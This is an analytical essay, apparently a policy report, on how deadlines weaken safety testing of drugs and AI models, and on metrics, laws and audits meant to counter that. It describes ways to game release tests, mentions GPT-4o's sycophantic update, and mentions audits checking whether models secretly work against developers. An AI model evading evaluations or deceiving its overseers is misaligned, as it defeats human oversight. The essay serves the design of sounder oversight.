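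The researchers also made a rough estimate of deaths. About 77 drugs a year win approval in December in the United States and the European Union, and a typical drug approved in another month draws about 1,200 reports. If the December drugs draw 20 percent more, that adds about 18,500 reports. If 7.6 percent of these concern deaths, as in the US data, that makes 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions produce estimates as high as 9,000. But anyone who suspects a drug can file a report, and a report does not establish that the drug caused the harm, so the estimate is more useful as a sign that the stakes are large than as a count of deaths.

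### Haste or harder cases

Carpenter's results could also arise without rushed reviews. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs quickly and spend longer on the doubtful ones, so the doubtful ones are approved closer to the deadline. Those drugs would cause more problems later however carefully reviewers examined them.

If this were the whole explanation, the drugs that missed their deadline should have the most problems, since they took longest. The 2008 study included these drugs in its comparison group, and that group still had fewer problems than the drugs approved just before the deadline. This is evidence against the explanation, though a separate figure for the late drugs would be more convincing. The agency may also extend a deadline by three months when a company submits major new data, as Pink Sheet's *A 3-Month Delay For A Better Label* describes, so some difficult drugs get extra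 time without counting as late.

A better check is to compare drugs approved six or ten months into review before 1992 with those approved at the same stage under the deadlines. If difficult drugs simply take that long to review, the earlier drugs should have caused just as many safety problems. In the 2012 study, Carpenter and colleagues report that a comparison of this kind supports their finding, but the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other changes between the two periods, including how closely the agency watched drugs after approval.

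Priority status is another possible confounder. Priority drugs have the shortest deadline, and in the FDA's 2017 study they had about 3.5 times the likelihood of a later boxed warning. Mezher (2017) notes in *Priority Review Drugs Have Higher Likelihood of Getting Boxed Warning After Approval* that doctors accept more risk from a drug for a serious illness. A crude comparison could therefore mistake the severity of the illness for the effect of haste. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status and found the same deadline effect on warnings and withdrawals in priority and standard reviews. They could not adjust for how doubtful the reviewers were about a particular drug.

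Comparing approvals by month is a cleaner test, because a drug does not become harder to judge in December. Regulators might still save their hardest cases for the end of the year, so Cohen and colleagues checked for this. December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, and they had not been under review longer. The difference in adverse effects remained after adjusting for market size and priority status.

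Companies might also time their weaker applications to come due in December, hoping for a lenient review. Cohen and colleagues used application dates to work out when each US drug was due, and found no more adverse effects among those due in December than among the others. This is evidence against strategic timing by companies, but it also slightly weakens the researchers' own explanation, that December reviews are hasty. If drugs due in December were more likely to get a hasty review that month, they should have shown some extra harm too. Due dates may be poor predictors of approval dates. Or the extra harm may come from the particular drugs that regulators choose to push through at the end of the year. Regulators would still be lowering the standard, but through their choice of drugs rather than by reading every file too quickly.

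A rushed review could do harm even when approval is the right decision. A drug's label sets out the dose, the warnings and the patients who should not take it, and reviewers usually settle it near the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time at this stage, and the inspectors found that deadlines encouraged a rush to finish labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines went before outside advisory committees less often. The evidence is weaker for drugs approved close to the deadline, because the drop was statistically significant in only one of two models.

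Taken together, the studies make it likely that some of the extra trouble comes from hurried decisions, though the share is unknown.

### What faster review gained

The 1992 act may not have made drugs less safe overall. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the act and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. This finding is compatible with a harmful deadline effect because the act also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved most reviews while the deadlines made the last-minute ones worse.

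Speed alone does not seem to be the problem either. In the study by Downing and colleagues, medicines reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times as many later safety events as the others. A priority drug approved at its six-month deadline belongs both to this group and to the near-deadline group, for which the estimate was 1.9. Multiplying the two estimates gives 0.87, slightly fewer events than for a slow review that ended far from any deadline. The quick reviews may have involved drugs that were easy to judge. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) describes a later economic study in which changes to the FDA's process sped up approval without reducing safety.

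The benefit of an earlier approval depends on the drug. The review *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a median health gain of 0.175 quality-adjusted life years per patient for priority drugs and 0.007 for standard ones. One such year equals a year of life in full health. If 100,000 patients a year would take a new drug, approving it four months sooner would let about 33,000 more patients get it. They would gain a total of about 5,800 years of full health at the priority figure and about 230 at the standard figure. Approval four months sooner could therefore justify a considerable risk for a priority drug but hardly any for a standard one. Research cited in the same review also found that priority drugs were twice as likely to need label changes after approval.

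Delay also does less visible harm. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center argues that companies develop fewer drugs when approval is slow and expensive. Cohen and colleagues accept that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried approval might be an improvement. But that would be a reason to lower the standard throughout the year, not just in the week before Thanksgiving.

### Trials that had already run

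The comparison with AI is limited, mainly because the drug deadlines shortened only the review. Companies had finished their human trials, which typically last five to ten years, before the FDA's review period began. A deadline therefore gave reviewers less time to interpret the evidence but did not reduce the amount of evidence they had. At an AI company, a fixed launch date can shorten the testing itself, and so can a short government review window if officials have to run their own tests within it. The closest match to the drug studies is the launch of GPT-4o, when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had little time to consider results that testers had already collected. The drug studies are much weaker evidence about what happens when a team runs 100 trials instead of 3,000.

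AI models also change after release. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o after the sycophancy update, while the median time from a drug's approval to its first safety event was 4.2 years in the study by Downing and colleagues. A quick repair reduces the harm from a missed fault, at least if users notice the fault and the model is still on the developer's servers. But frequent updates can make even a careful review out of date within weeks, whereas a drug's active ingredient stays the same while the drug is on sale.

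## Metrics that make missing evidence count

A company can remove much of the reward for testing less by having its release gate measure how much testers have established about a model. Every trial that nobody ran then counts against release. Companies and researchers already use some of these metrics, while others are only proposals. A determined team can game any of them, though this usually takes more effort than skipping a test.

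### An upper bound instead of a clean record

Suppose a developer replaces the condition "no failures observed" with a requirement that the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate be no higher than 0.1 percent. This bound falls as the developer runs more trials without a failure.

| Trials | Failures | Pass rate | Upper bound | "No failures" gate | Upper-bound gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
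| 100 | 0 | 100% | 2.95% | Pass | Fail |
| 520 | 0 | 100% | 0.57% | Pass | Fail |
| 3,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.10% | Pass | Pass |
| 3,000 | 3 | 99.9% | 0.26% | Fail | Fail |
| 7,752 | 3 | 99.96% | 0.10% | Fail | Pass |

The three clean tests all score 100 percent on the old metric, but only the longest one passes the new gate. A model with a few failures can also pass if the test was long enough to show that its failures are rare.

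Under the new gate, a team with a good model gains by planning a longer test, whereas under the old gate every extra trial was only another chance to fail. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses, a tenth of the limit, has a 74 percent chance of passing a test of 2,995 trials, the shortest that can meet the new condition, because a test of that length allows no failures. The chance rises to 92 percent with 4,742 trials and one allowed failure, and to 99 percent with 7,752 trials and three allowed failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5 percent chance of passing in each case, so the longer tests help only the better model.

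This works only if the team chooses the number of trials beforehand. If it starts with 2,995 trials and extends the test to 4,742 after one failure and to 6,294 after two, a model that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass about 9 percent of the time. The bound covers only failures the judge recognises on the kind of prompt tested, so the team could also improve its result by picking easy prompts or a lenient judge.

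The arithmetic is old, but outsiders can rarely apply it to AI models. Calculating a bound requires the exact numbers of failures and trials, and when Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers, only one result included both.

### What xAI's thresholds left open

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published numerical conditions for release and later withdrew them. In a February 2025 draft, xAI (2025) wrote "X%" where the thresholds would go. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two conditions. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

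The passages that set these thresholds do not specify a number of queries. A model that refused 20 out of 20 queries would meet the first condition, although its true answer rate could be as high as 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes at least 59 refusals in a row.

They also don't specify how many times testers ask each query. If a model has a 4 percent chance of answering a restricted query on each attempt, it meets the condition when testers ask each query once. If they ask ten times and count a query as answered when any attempt works, the rate is 34 percent, and with 100 attempts it is 98 percent. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI also did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks, the techniques people use to get around a model's refusals.

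A threshold also has little effect if the company can set it aside. xAI reasoned that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, were not a serious concern because few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that the threshold made no exception for intended use, and that xAI did not disclose whether the model met the one-in-20 limit.

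xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the version in effect since 30 June 2026, contains neither number. xAI still applies acceptance criteria with a safety margin, but it bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluation methods were. This is partly an improvement because reviewers can now discount a test of 20 queries. But outsiders cannot check whether they did, and a team in a hurry can argue that almost any test was reliable enough. A condition such as "an upper bound below 5 percent, with ten attempts per query and the best known jailbreaks" would be harder to dispute.

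### Scores as a curve

Attack success rates are hard to compare when they are measured over different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing the three-year survival rate of patients on one treatment with the two-year rate of patients on another. Including more patients would not make that comparison valid. The researchers argue that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if testers specify what counts as success, which requests attackers would send, and what resources the attackers have.

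Testers can report the score as a curve over the number of attempts or the computing budget, instead of at a single level of effort. The release gate can then use the point on the curve that matches a realistic attacker. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it solves fewer than 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks with 100 million tokens, which a criminal group could easily afford. The team tests with smaller budgets, and the model solves 8 percent of the tasks with 1 million tokens and 15 percent with 10 million. The model would pass a gate based only on the reported scores.

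The gate could fill in the missing point by extending the trend. Another tenfold increase would then add seven points, for an estimate of 22 percent, and the model would fail. The team could overturn this only by running the larger test and showing that the curve flattens. If the team had tested only with 1 million tokens, there would be no trend to extend, and the model would not pass. A steady rise is a reasonable default assumption for cyber tasks, where the UK AI Security Institute found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount.

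A team can flatten the curve by equipping the model badly. If the model has no way to save notes, for example, it may get stuck after a million tokens and gain nothing from the rest, and its curve will look like that of a model that lacks the ability. Testers can check for this by using the same setup to run an older model known to solve some of the long tasks. If the older model also gets stuck, the setup is at fault.

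The institute's experiments showed that testers can measure such curves at moderate cost, and that the curves reveal abilities that tests with a small budget miss. No release depended on the results, so the experiments provide no evidence of how teams would respond to such a gate.

### Plans fixed before the test

Preregistration means writing down a test's plan before running it and giving the plan to someone who will keep it. For a release test, the plan would name the model version, the prompt source, the number of trials, the stopping rule and the result that counts as a pass. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should detect and the decision criteria.

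A team with a test plan can still run several tests and report only the best. To prevent this, the team also has to disclose every run, and the release gate has to treat a registered run without a result as a failure, so that hiding a bad result gains nothing. The evaluator in Henry and Ottaviani's model similarly draws unfavorable conclusions from undisclosed days of testing.

Private practice runs do limited damage when the official test uses new prompts. Suppose a team secretly tests five versions, picks the one that did best, and registers a single official test of it with 3,000 new prompts. If that version fails once in 1,000 uses, it has only a 5 percent chance of passing, because its luck in practice does not carry over to new prompts. If the team may register five official tests and needs to pass only one, the chance rises to about 22 percent. A registry should therefore limit the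 number of official tests, or require more trials for each as their number grows.

The most likely loophole is declaring a run invalid. Some runs are invalid, as when OpenAI found that it had tested GPT-6 Astra's medical ability with the wrong configuration. But a team has a strong motive to look for a configuration problem when it sees a failure on the 40th trial, and almost no motive after 3,000 trials without a failure. The plan should list the faults that void a run, and the person who decides whether one of those faults occurred should not know the run's result.

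Kaur draws on medicine, which came to require preregistered trials of adequate size after drug disasters such as thalidomide. Kaur proposes the same practice for AI testing but has not tried it. A week spent on the plan hardly matters in a drug trial that lasts years, but an AI developer may change its model several times in that week.

### Speed and failures together

Even with a well-designed release gate, a manager whose bonus depends on days to launch will press for the shortest plan the gate permits. One remedy is to judge the same people on both speed and failures, so that failures caused by skipped tests count against the time saved.

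Software companies already do this, many of them with metrics from DORA, a Google research programme. Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) describes five metrics. Three measure throughput: how long a change takes to reach users, how often the team releases changes, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. The other two measure instability. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the rework rate is the share that were unplanned and made because of an incident.

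The 2025 report drew on a survey of nearly 5,000 people. Those who used AI more reported higher throughput and higher instability than otherwise similar people who used it less. In 2024, AI use was also associated with higher instability, but with lower throughput. A company that tracked only throughput in 2025 would have seen a success and missed the instability.

Google found no evidence that AI use weakened the link between instability and its usual harms, such as burnout and poorer products. This counts against the argument that instability matters less when a team can repair faults quickly. The survey cannot establish that AI use or a lack of testing caused the instability. One developer told the researchers that managers expected more work sooner and set harder deadlines, which would fit the economic models, but this is a single account.

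Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) turns these findings into a financial model. It treats the rise in instability as a temporary cost of adopting AI, although two annual surveys had already found the link between them. In its main example, a company makes 50 releases a year, 5 percent of them fail, and each failure causes four hours of downtime at $100,000 an hour, for a total of $1 million a year. With AI, the company makes 56 releases and 6 percent fail, which raises the total to $1.344 million. The increase is the $344,000 loss that InfoQ (2026) reports. The rise in the failure rate from 5 to 6 percent is assumed, not measured.

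The calculation still shows what a pair of metrics can do. About $120,000 of the extra loss comes from making more releases, and $224,000 comes from the higher failure rate. In the same model, six additional features bring in nearly $1 million in revenue, so on these two items the company still gains by going faster. If an hour of downtime cost $1 million, the added loss would be $3.44 million and the company would lose money. Pairing the metrics shows the tradeoff, but somebody still has to put a price on failure, and a company may set that price too low when the public bears most of the harm.

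A team can lower its change fail rate without making fewer mistakes. If 3 of 50 releases fail, the rate is 6 percent. If the team splits the same work into 100 smaller releases and the same three faults get through, the rate is 3 percent. Small releases are often good practice because they make faults easier to find, so a manager cannot simply forbid them. A release also counts as failed only if someone notices that it needs immediate repair. If a model gives one user in a million instructions for making a poison, that fault might never lead to a repair. Paired metrics suit common and visible faults, but a developer needs something else for rare ones.

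### Planted faults

A developer can measure how much a test catches by planting faults for the testers to find. Suppose a colleague outside the test team builds a copy of the model with 20 separate faults, each of which appears about once in 1,000 uses. A test of 100 trials will typically catch two of them, a test of 520 trials will catch eight, and a test of 3,000 will catch 19. All three tests might find no faults in the real model, but their catch rates on the altered copy, which fall when testers skip trials, show how much evidence each clean result provides.

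The same method can measure the quality of review, which is otherwise hard to see. A manager could slip 40 harmful transcripts into the pile that reviewers read. If the reviewers flag 28 of them, they are catching about 70 percent, and if they also report seven real violations, the true number is probably nearer ten. Reviewers who skim because the launch is on Friday will flag fewer of both the planted and the real violations. The estimate will still be about ten on average, but the manager will be able to detect the skimming from the lower catch rate.

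The catch rate is uncertain when few faults are planted. A test that catches 19 of 20 may catch as few as 78 percent of such faults in the long run. A greater weakness is that the catch rate depends on which faults someone chooses to plant. If each fault appears once in 20 uses, 100 trials will almost certainly catch them all, and the quick team will look as thorough as the slow one. The planted faults should be about as rare as the safety claim requires, and the test team should have no say in choosing them.

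Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because people can plant only the faults they can imagine. Shi and colleagues' study of real software failures is consistent with this. A low catch rate shows fairly clearly that a test is inadequate, but a high one is weaker evidence that the test is adequate.

In AI testing, the nearest equivalent is a reference model known to have a dangerous ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. Publishing that rate would take little extra work. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a test found nothing because the new model is safe or because the test rarely finds anything.

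### Hidden and refreshed questions

A long test proves little if the developer has trained the model on the questions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) write in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies have sometimes tried several model variants to do well on particular benchmarks, and that something similar might happen with safety tests. Kaur proposes that independent bodies control access to sets of test questions so that developers can't prepare for them.

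Comparing a model's scores on public and hidden questions can show how much a good score depends on familiarity with the public ones. Suppose a new model handles 99 percent of the public questions safely and 93 percent of the hidden ones. The hidden questions might just be harder, but if an older model that never saw either set scores 93 percent on both, the two sets are probably equally hard and the new model's extra six points come from familiarity with the public set.

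Hidden questions do not stay hidden for long when the model runs on the developer's servers, because testers have to send the questions there and the developer can keep a copy. Even without copies, a developer that learns its score after every attempt can try small changes and keep the ones that help. To reduce these risks, testers can tell the developer only whether the model passed, limit the number of attempts, and retire questions after use.

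Each of these measures has drawbacks. Replacing 3,000 questions for every release is a lot of work, and for some subjects, such as unpublished software flaws, even one good question is expensive. Testers who can produce only a few new questions may end up with a hidden set too small to prove anything about rare failures. Their best option may be to use a large public set to establish the bound and a smaller hidden one to check whether the public results can be trusted.

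### A charge for failures after release

All the designs so far apply before launch. A company can also penalize a team after launch, for example by holding back part of its launch bonus for a year and reducing it for each serious failure that a proper test would have caught.

In the earlier model, a release team that bears a fifth of the expected loss from missed faults and receives a bonus for speed does no testing. If the company adds a charge equal to another 60 percent of the loss, the team tests for 14 days. If only half of the failures are discovered, the expected charge falls by half and the team tests for nine days. Doubling the charge for each discovered failure would restore the 14 days. Holding back the bonus also affects managers who change jobs before the faults appear, which ordinary concern for the company's reputation does not.

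However, the charge also gives teams a new incentive to avoid finding failures after release. A team could monitor the released model less and so report fewer failures, much as the hospitals that scanned the fewest patients reported the fewest blood clots. Reports from outsiders cannot fully make up for this because, as xAI pointed out in its 2025 framework, most people use AI models in private, so public reports reveal less than they do on a social network. A company could charge more for failures that outsiders find first than for those the team reports itself, and set the amount of monitoring separately so that the team cannot cut it.

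A charge also works poorly for the worst harms. No team's bonus could cover the damage from a catastrophe, and a failure expected once in 50 years is unlikely to happen during the one year that a bonus is held back. Support for this design comes from economic theory, not from experience at AI companies.

### Standards for reporting test effort

Most of these designs require testers to state how much testing they did. STREAM, a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models, covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. For full credit, a report has to give the number of questions and runs, the exact version tested, the limits on tokens and time, and the checks on the grading. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate how far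 that version differs from the released one.

Two of the items directly concern haste. A report should state how long people had to interpret the results before release. For GPT-4o, this would have shown how little time the Safety Advisory Group had. A report should also state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered these criteria before testing. Registering them makes it harder to decide after a test that a score was never worrying.

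STREAM grades how a test is reported, not how rigorous it was, so a developer could earn credit for openly reporting 20 questions, one run and an afternoon of review. To make the checklist a condition of release, a company or regulator could fill every blank with the worst plausible answer, so that leaving a field empty would never help a developer. If a report gives no number of runs, they would assume one. If it claims "no failures" without a number of trials, they would set the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent, the figure for a single trial.

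Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as the test questions or the methods that defeated a safeguard. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which can confirm in the report that it has seen them. This removes an obvious excuse for leaving fields blank, as long as that body has time to read what it receives.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three reports that developers published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. But this comparison cannot show whether the standard leads anyone to test more.

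### Paperwork, duplicates and delay

More reporting may just produce more paperwork. Kaur's template for a clean result has 22 fields, which a developer should fill in for each kind of harm and each model. With ten kinds of harm, that makes 220 entries per release. Kaur replies that developers already have the data when they finish a test. That addresses the concern about extra work, but a team can still complete a form without thinking about the model. The doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o came from experts, not from the formal tests.

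A form can include space for such doubts. Under STREAM, a report should describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. A company could also base the release decision on a few numbers, such as the upper bound and the catch rate for planted faults, and check the remaining fields in a random sample of reports. That would keep most of the benefit of the longer form with much less reading.

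A different problem is that a team can reach a large trial count by rewording the same prompts. Suppose 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The rough correction that Kaur uses counts them as only about 880 independent prompts. The upper bound after a clean result is then 0.34 percent, so the model fails a gate set at 0.1 percent. The team would need about 10,200 such prompts to pass. Writing 3,000 unrelated prompts might take less work, and the gate should encourage teams to do that.

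The gate can use a bound that allows for these families, but the correlation is hard to measure in the case that matters, when a model passes every trial. The results are then all the same, so they don't show how strongly failures would cluster. Testers have to take the correlation from earlier models that did fail, or assume a high value. If the team being judged is allowed to choose the value, it will probably choose a low one.

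Prompts in some public test sets are already somewhat alike. Kaur found that prompts in two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user messages. Part of this gap is expected because harmful requests differ from everyday ones, and the comparison does not measure how closely the sets resemble real attacks. But it suggests that testers would learn less from adding more prompts of the same kind than they might expect from the larger total.

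Delay is the most serious objection, because holding back a useful system also does harm. If a good model fails a short test by bad luck, the remedy is the longer test, which allows a few failures. A team that can run its trials in parallel may lose less time with the longer test than by repeating a short one.

The gate can also be stricter when the stakes are higher. A fault that helps someone build a weapon should face a stricter gate than one that makes a model slightly rude. By Kaur's rule, someone who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release ten times as bad as a needless delay should ask for about 4,600 clean trials when the worrying failure rate is 0.1 percent. If the unsafe release is only twice as bad, about 1,400 are enough.

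For very rare harms, no such adjustment is enough. If the worrying rate is one in 100,000 and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, the rule requires about 921,000 clean trials. A gate with that requirement would block every model or, more likely, the company would stop applying it. Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean results cannot certify the model against such a harm, and name the other evidence they rely on.

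A developer can also release a model in stages and collect evidence as it goes. For example, xAI's 2026 framework includes the option of giving only trusted partners access to a model's full abilities at first. A million monitored conversations with such partners would provide a good deal of evidence about accidental failures in ordinary work but very little about deliberate misuse, because a company chooses trusted partners for being unlikely to attempt it.

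## Rules on testing time and on who decides

A company can rewrite a release gate it wrote itself, as xAI did when it withdrew its numerical thresholds. Governments can set conditions that a company can't change on its own, including how long testing should last. The effect of a time limit depends heavily on what happens if testing isn't finished by then. If the developer may sell the model anyway, it gains from a slow test when it expects a bad result. If it must wait for testing to finish, it has a reason to give testers early access and answer their questions quickly, though the testers have less reason to hurry.

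### Europe's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the European Union's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

A company that signs the Code must give its test teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their evaluations. For most risks and methods, the Code suggests at least 20 business days, four times as long as OpenAI's team had for its catastrophic-risk evaluations of GPT-4o. But the Code gives this figure only as an example of an appropriate period, so a company could argue that a familiar automated test needs only five days.

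The Code's terms on resources address several of the shortcuts described earlier. Testers should have enough computing for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. They must also bring out the model's abilities at least as well as likely misusers could. A token budget far below what a criminal group can afford would fail that condition. The Code lists large enough samples as one sign of a valid test but sets no minimum number of trials, so a company could spend the full four weeks on 100 trials, see no failures, and learn only that the failure rate is probably below 2.95 percent.

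A company must complete a full risk assessment before it releases the model, even if it runs out of time. It may go ahead only if it determines for itself that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, receives a report by the launch date, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and has already sent its reasons for proceeding. The office might therefore first see the detailed test results three weeks after the model's release.

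That report must describe the testers' access and resources and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A regulator could notice from it that a test lasted two days, but probably too late to affect the launch. From August 2026, the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers of these models. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

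Companies must also have qualified outsiders test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot appoint anyone suitable. It must then account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk, so in principle the missing evidence counts against release.

The second exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for each risk. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would raise the risk.

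This can save time, because repeating a month of tests on a nearly unchanged model may reveal little. Its weak point is the quick benchmarks. As the experiments on computing budgets showed, a test with a low token cap can give two models the same score even though the newer one can solve much longer tasks. Small differences can also add up. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the last, the fifth is ten points above the original. The Code does not explicitly forbid such a chain of comparisons, but a company could avoid the problem by always comparing a new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

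The Code also lists signs of a healthy company, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence for risk assessors. One way to meet its terms on responsibility is to put a senior executive who has no responsibility for research or products in charge of monitoring risk. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to assign speed and careful work to separate jobs.

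### The American review window

Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use classified tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The European Code suggests testing for at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, which would take up nearly all of that period.

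Participation is voluntary. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing or approval requirement. A developer could offer three days of access, or none, and could release a model even after the government had found a serious problem. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on the order, think developers that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, which gives developers some reason to take part.

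On the same day, OpenAI proposed a mandatory review of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the models and recommend precautions, but could not block a launch. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

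In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that such a rule constrains developers least when the evaluator is most overloaded. Suppose CAISI can review only one model at a time, each review takes 20 days, and three developers submit models in the same week. It will finish the reviews on days 20, 40 and 60. With a 30-day deadline, two of the three models would be released without a completed review, which gives a developer worried about the result a reason to submit in a busy week.

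Khan suggests funding CAISI according to the number of models it has to evaluate, or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. A 30-day extension would be enough for all three models in the example, but a fourth would finish on day 80 and still miss the deadline. An extension would therefore make the problem rarer but would not determine what happens when the extended deadline passes. Money alone may not be enough either. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more.

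A good argument for OpenAI's rule is that without a final deadline, an agency could keep a product off the market by doing nothing, and an agency short of staff might do so unintentionally. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but considers the lack of any hard stop a real loss for safety. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer who launches against CAISI's advice would have to publish the findings and its response, and could be liable for severe harm, but neither publication nor liability would undo a catastrophe. A compromise would be to let the developer release the model only to vetted partners when the deadline passes, and to everyone once the review is complete.

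OpenAI's plan would also override state laws that cover the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working evaluation methods, the state rules would be gone and the federal ones would not yet work.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026, combines parts of both approaches. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, and release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This would restrict release much more than CAISI's advice would. But if the government did not complete the process in time, the developer could release the model.

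| Rule or proposal | Time for testing | If testing is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days, as an example | The company must wait until it judges the risk acceptable |
| US executive order | Up to 30 days, voluntary | The company may release |
| OpenAI's proposal | A deadline set by Congress | The company may release without penalty |
| Khan's alternative | A deadline and a limited extension | The company waits until the extension ends |
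| American AI Security Act | 30 days, possibly 30 more | The company may release |

Other American proposals would let the government intervene but don't set a period for tests. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the government license independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a different approach that senators were discussing in September, under which the secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products.

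After 100 trials without a failure, nobody can prove either that a model is dangerous or that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. This lack of evidence helps the developer if the government must show an imminent risk, but it counts against the developer if the developer must show that it took reasonable care and a court or regulator considers 100 trials too few.

Neither approach had become law by the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November. President Trump said in September that existing powers were sufficient, which made any new law unlikely. He preferred the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

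Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the Accord's four layers of control as safety controls during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The committee could be useful if its members' pay doesn't depend on launch dates. But the Accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on how to test.

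### What outside testers are allowed to see

Outside testers see only what developers choose to show them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can give. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems. Higher levels require deeper access to private information, and the fourth is continuous checking meant to remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The highest levels need more technical work before anyone can apply them.

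A short review of one model cannot show everything a regulator would want to know. Testers with access to a finished model can measure how often it gives harmful answers, but they cannot learn from this how the company uses the model internally, how well it protects the weights, or whether managers ignored a warning. To answer these questions, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation.

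In November 2026 OpenAI began a programme that partly follows this approach. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

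Apollo's team has six people working for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is two person-years of work, whereas some outside testers have had only a few days before a launch. With this much time, the team can look for the causes of a result as well as measure it. For example, it will check the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers.

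OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors can learn. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An employee worried about a rushed test is also less likely to speak up if the company will hear about the conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

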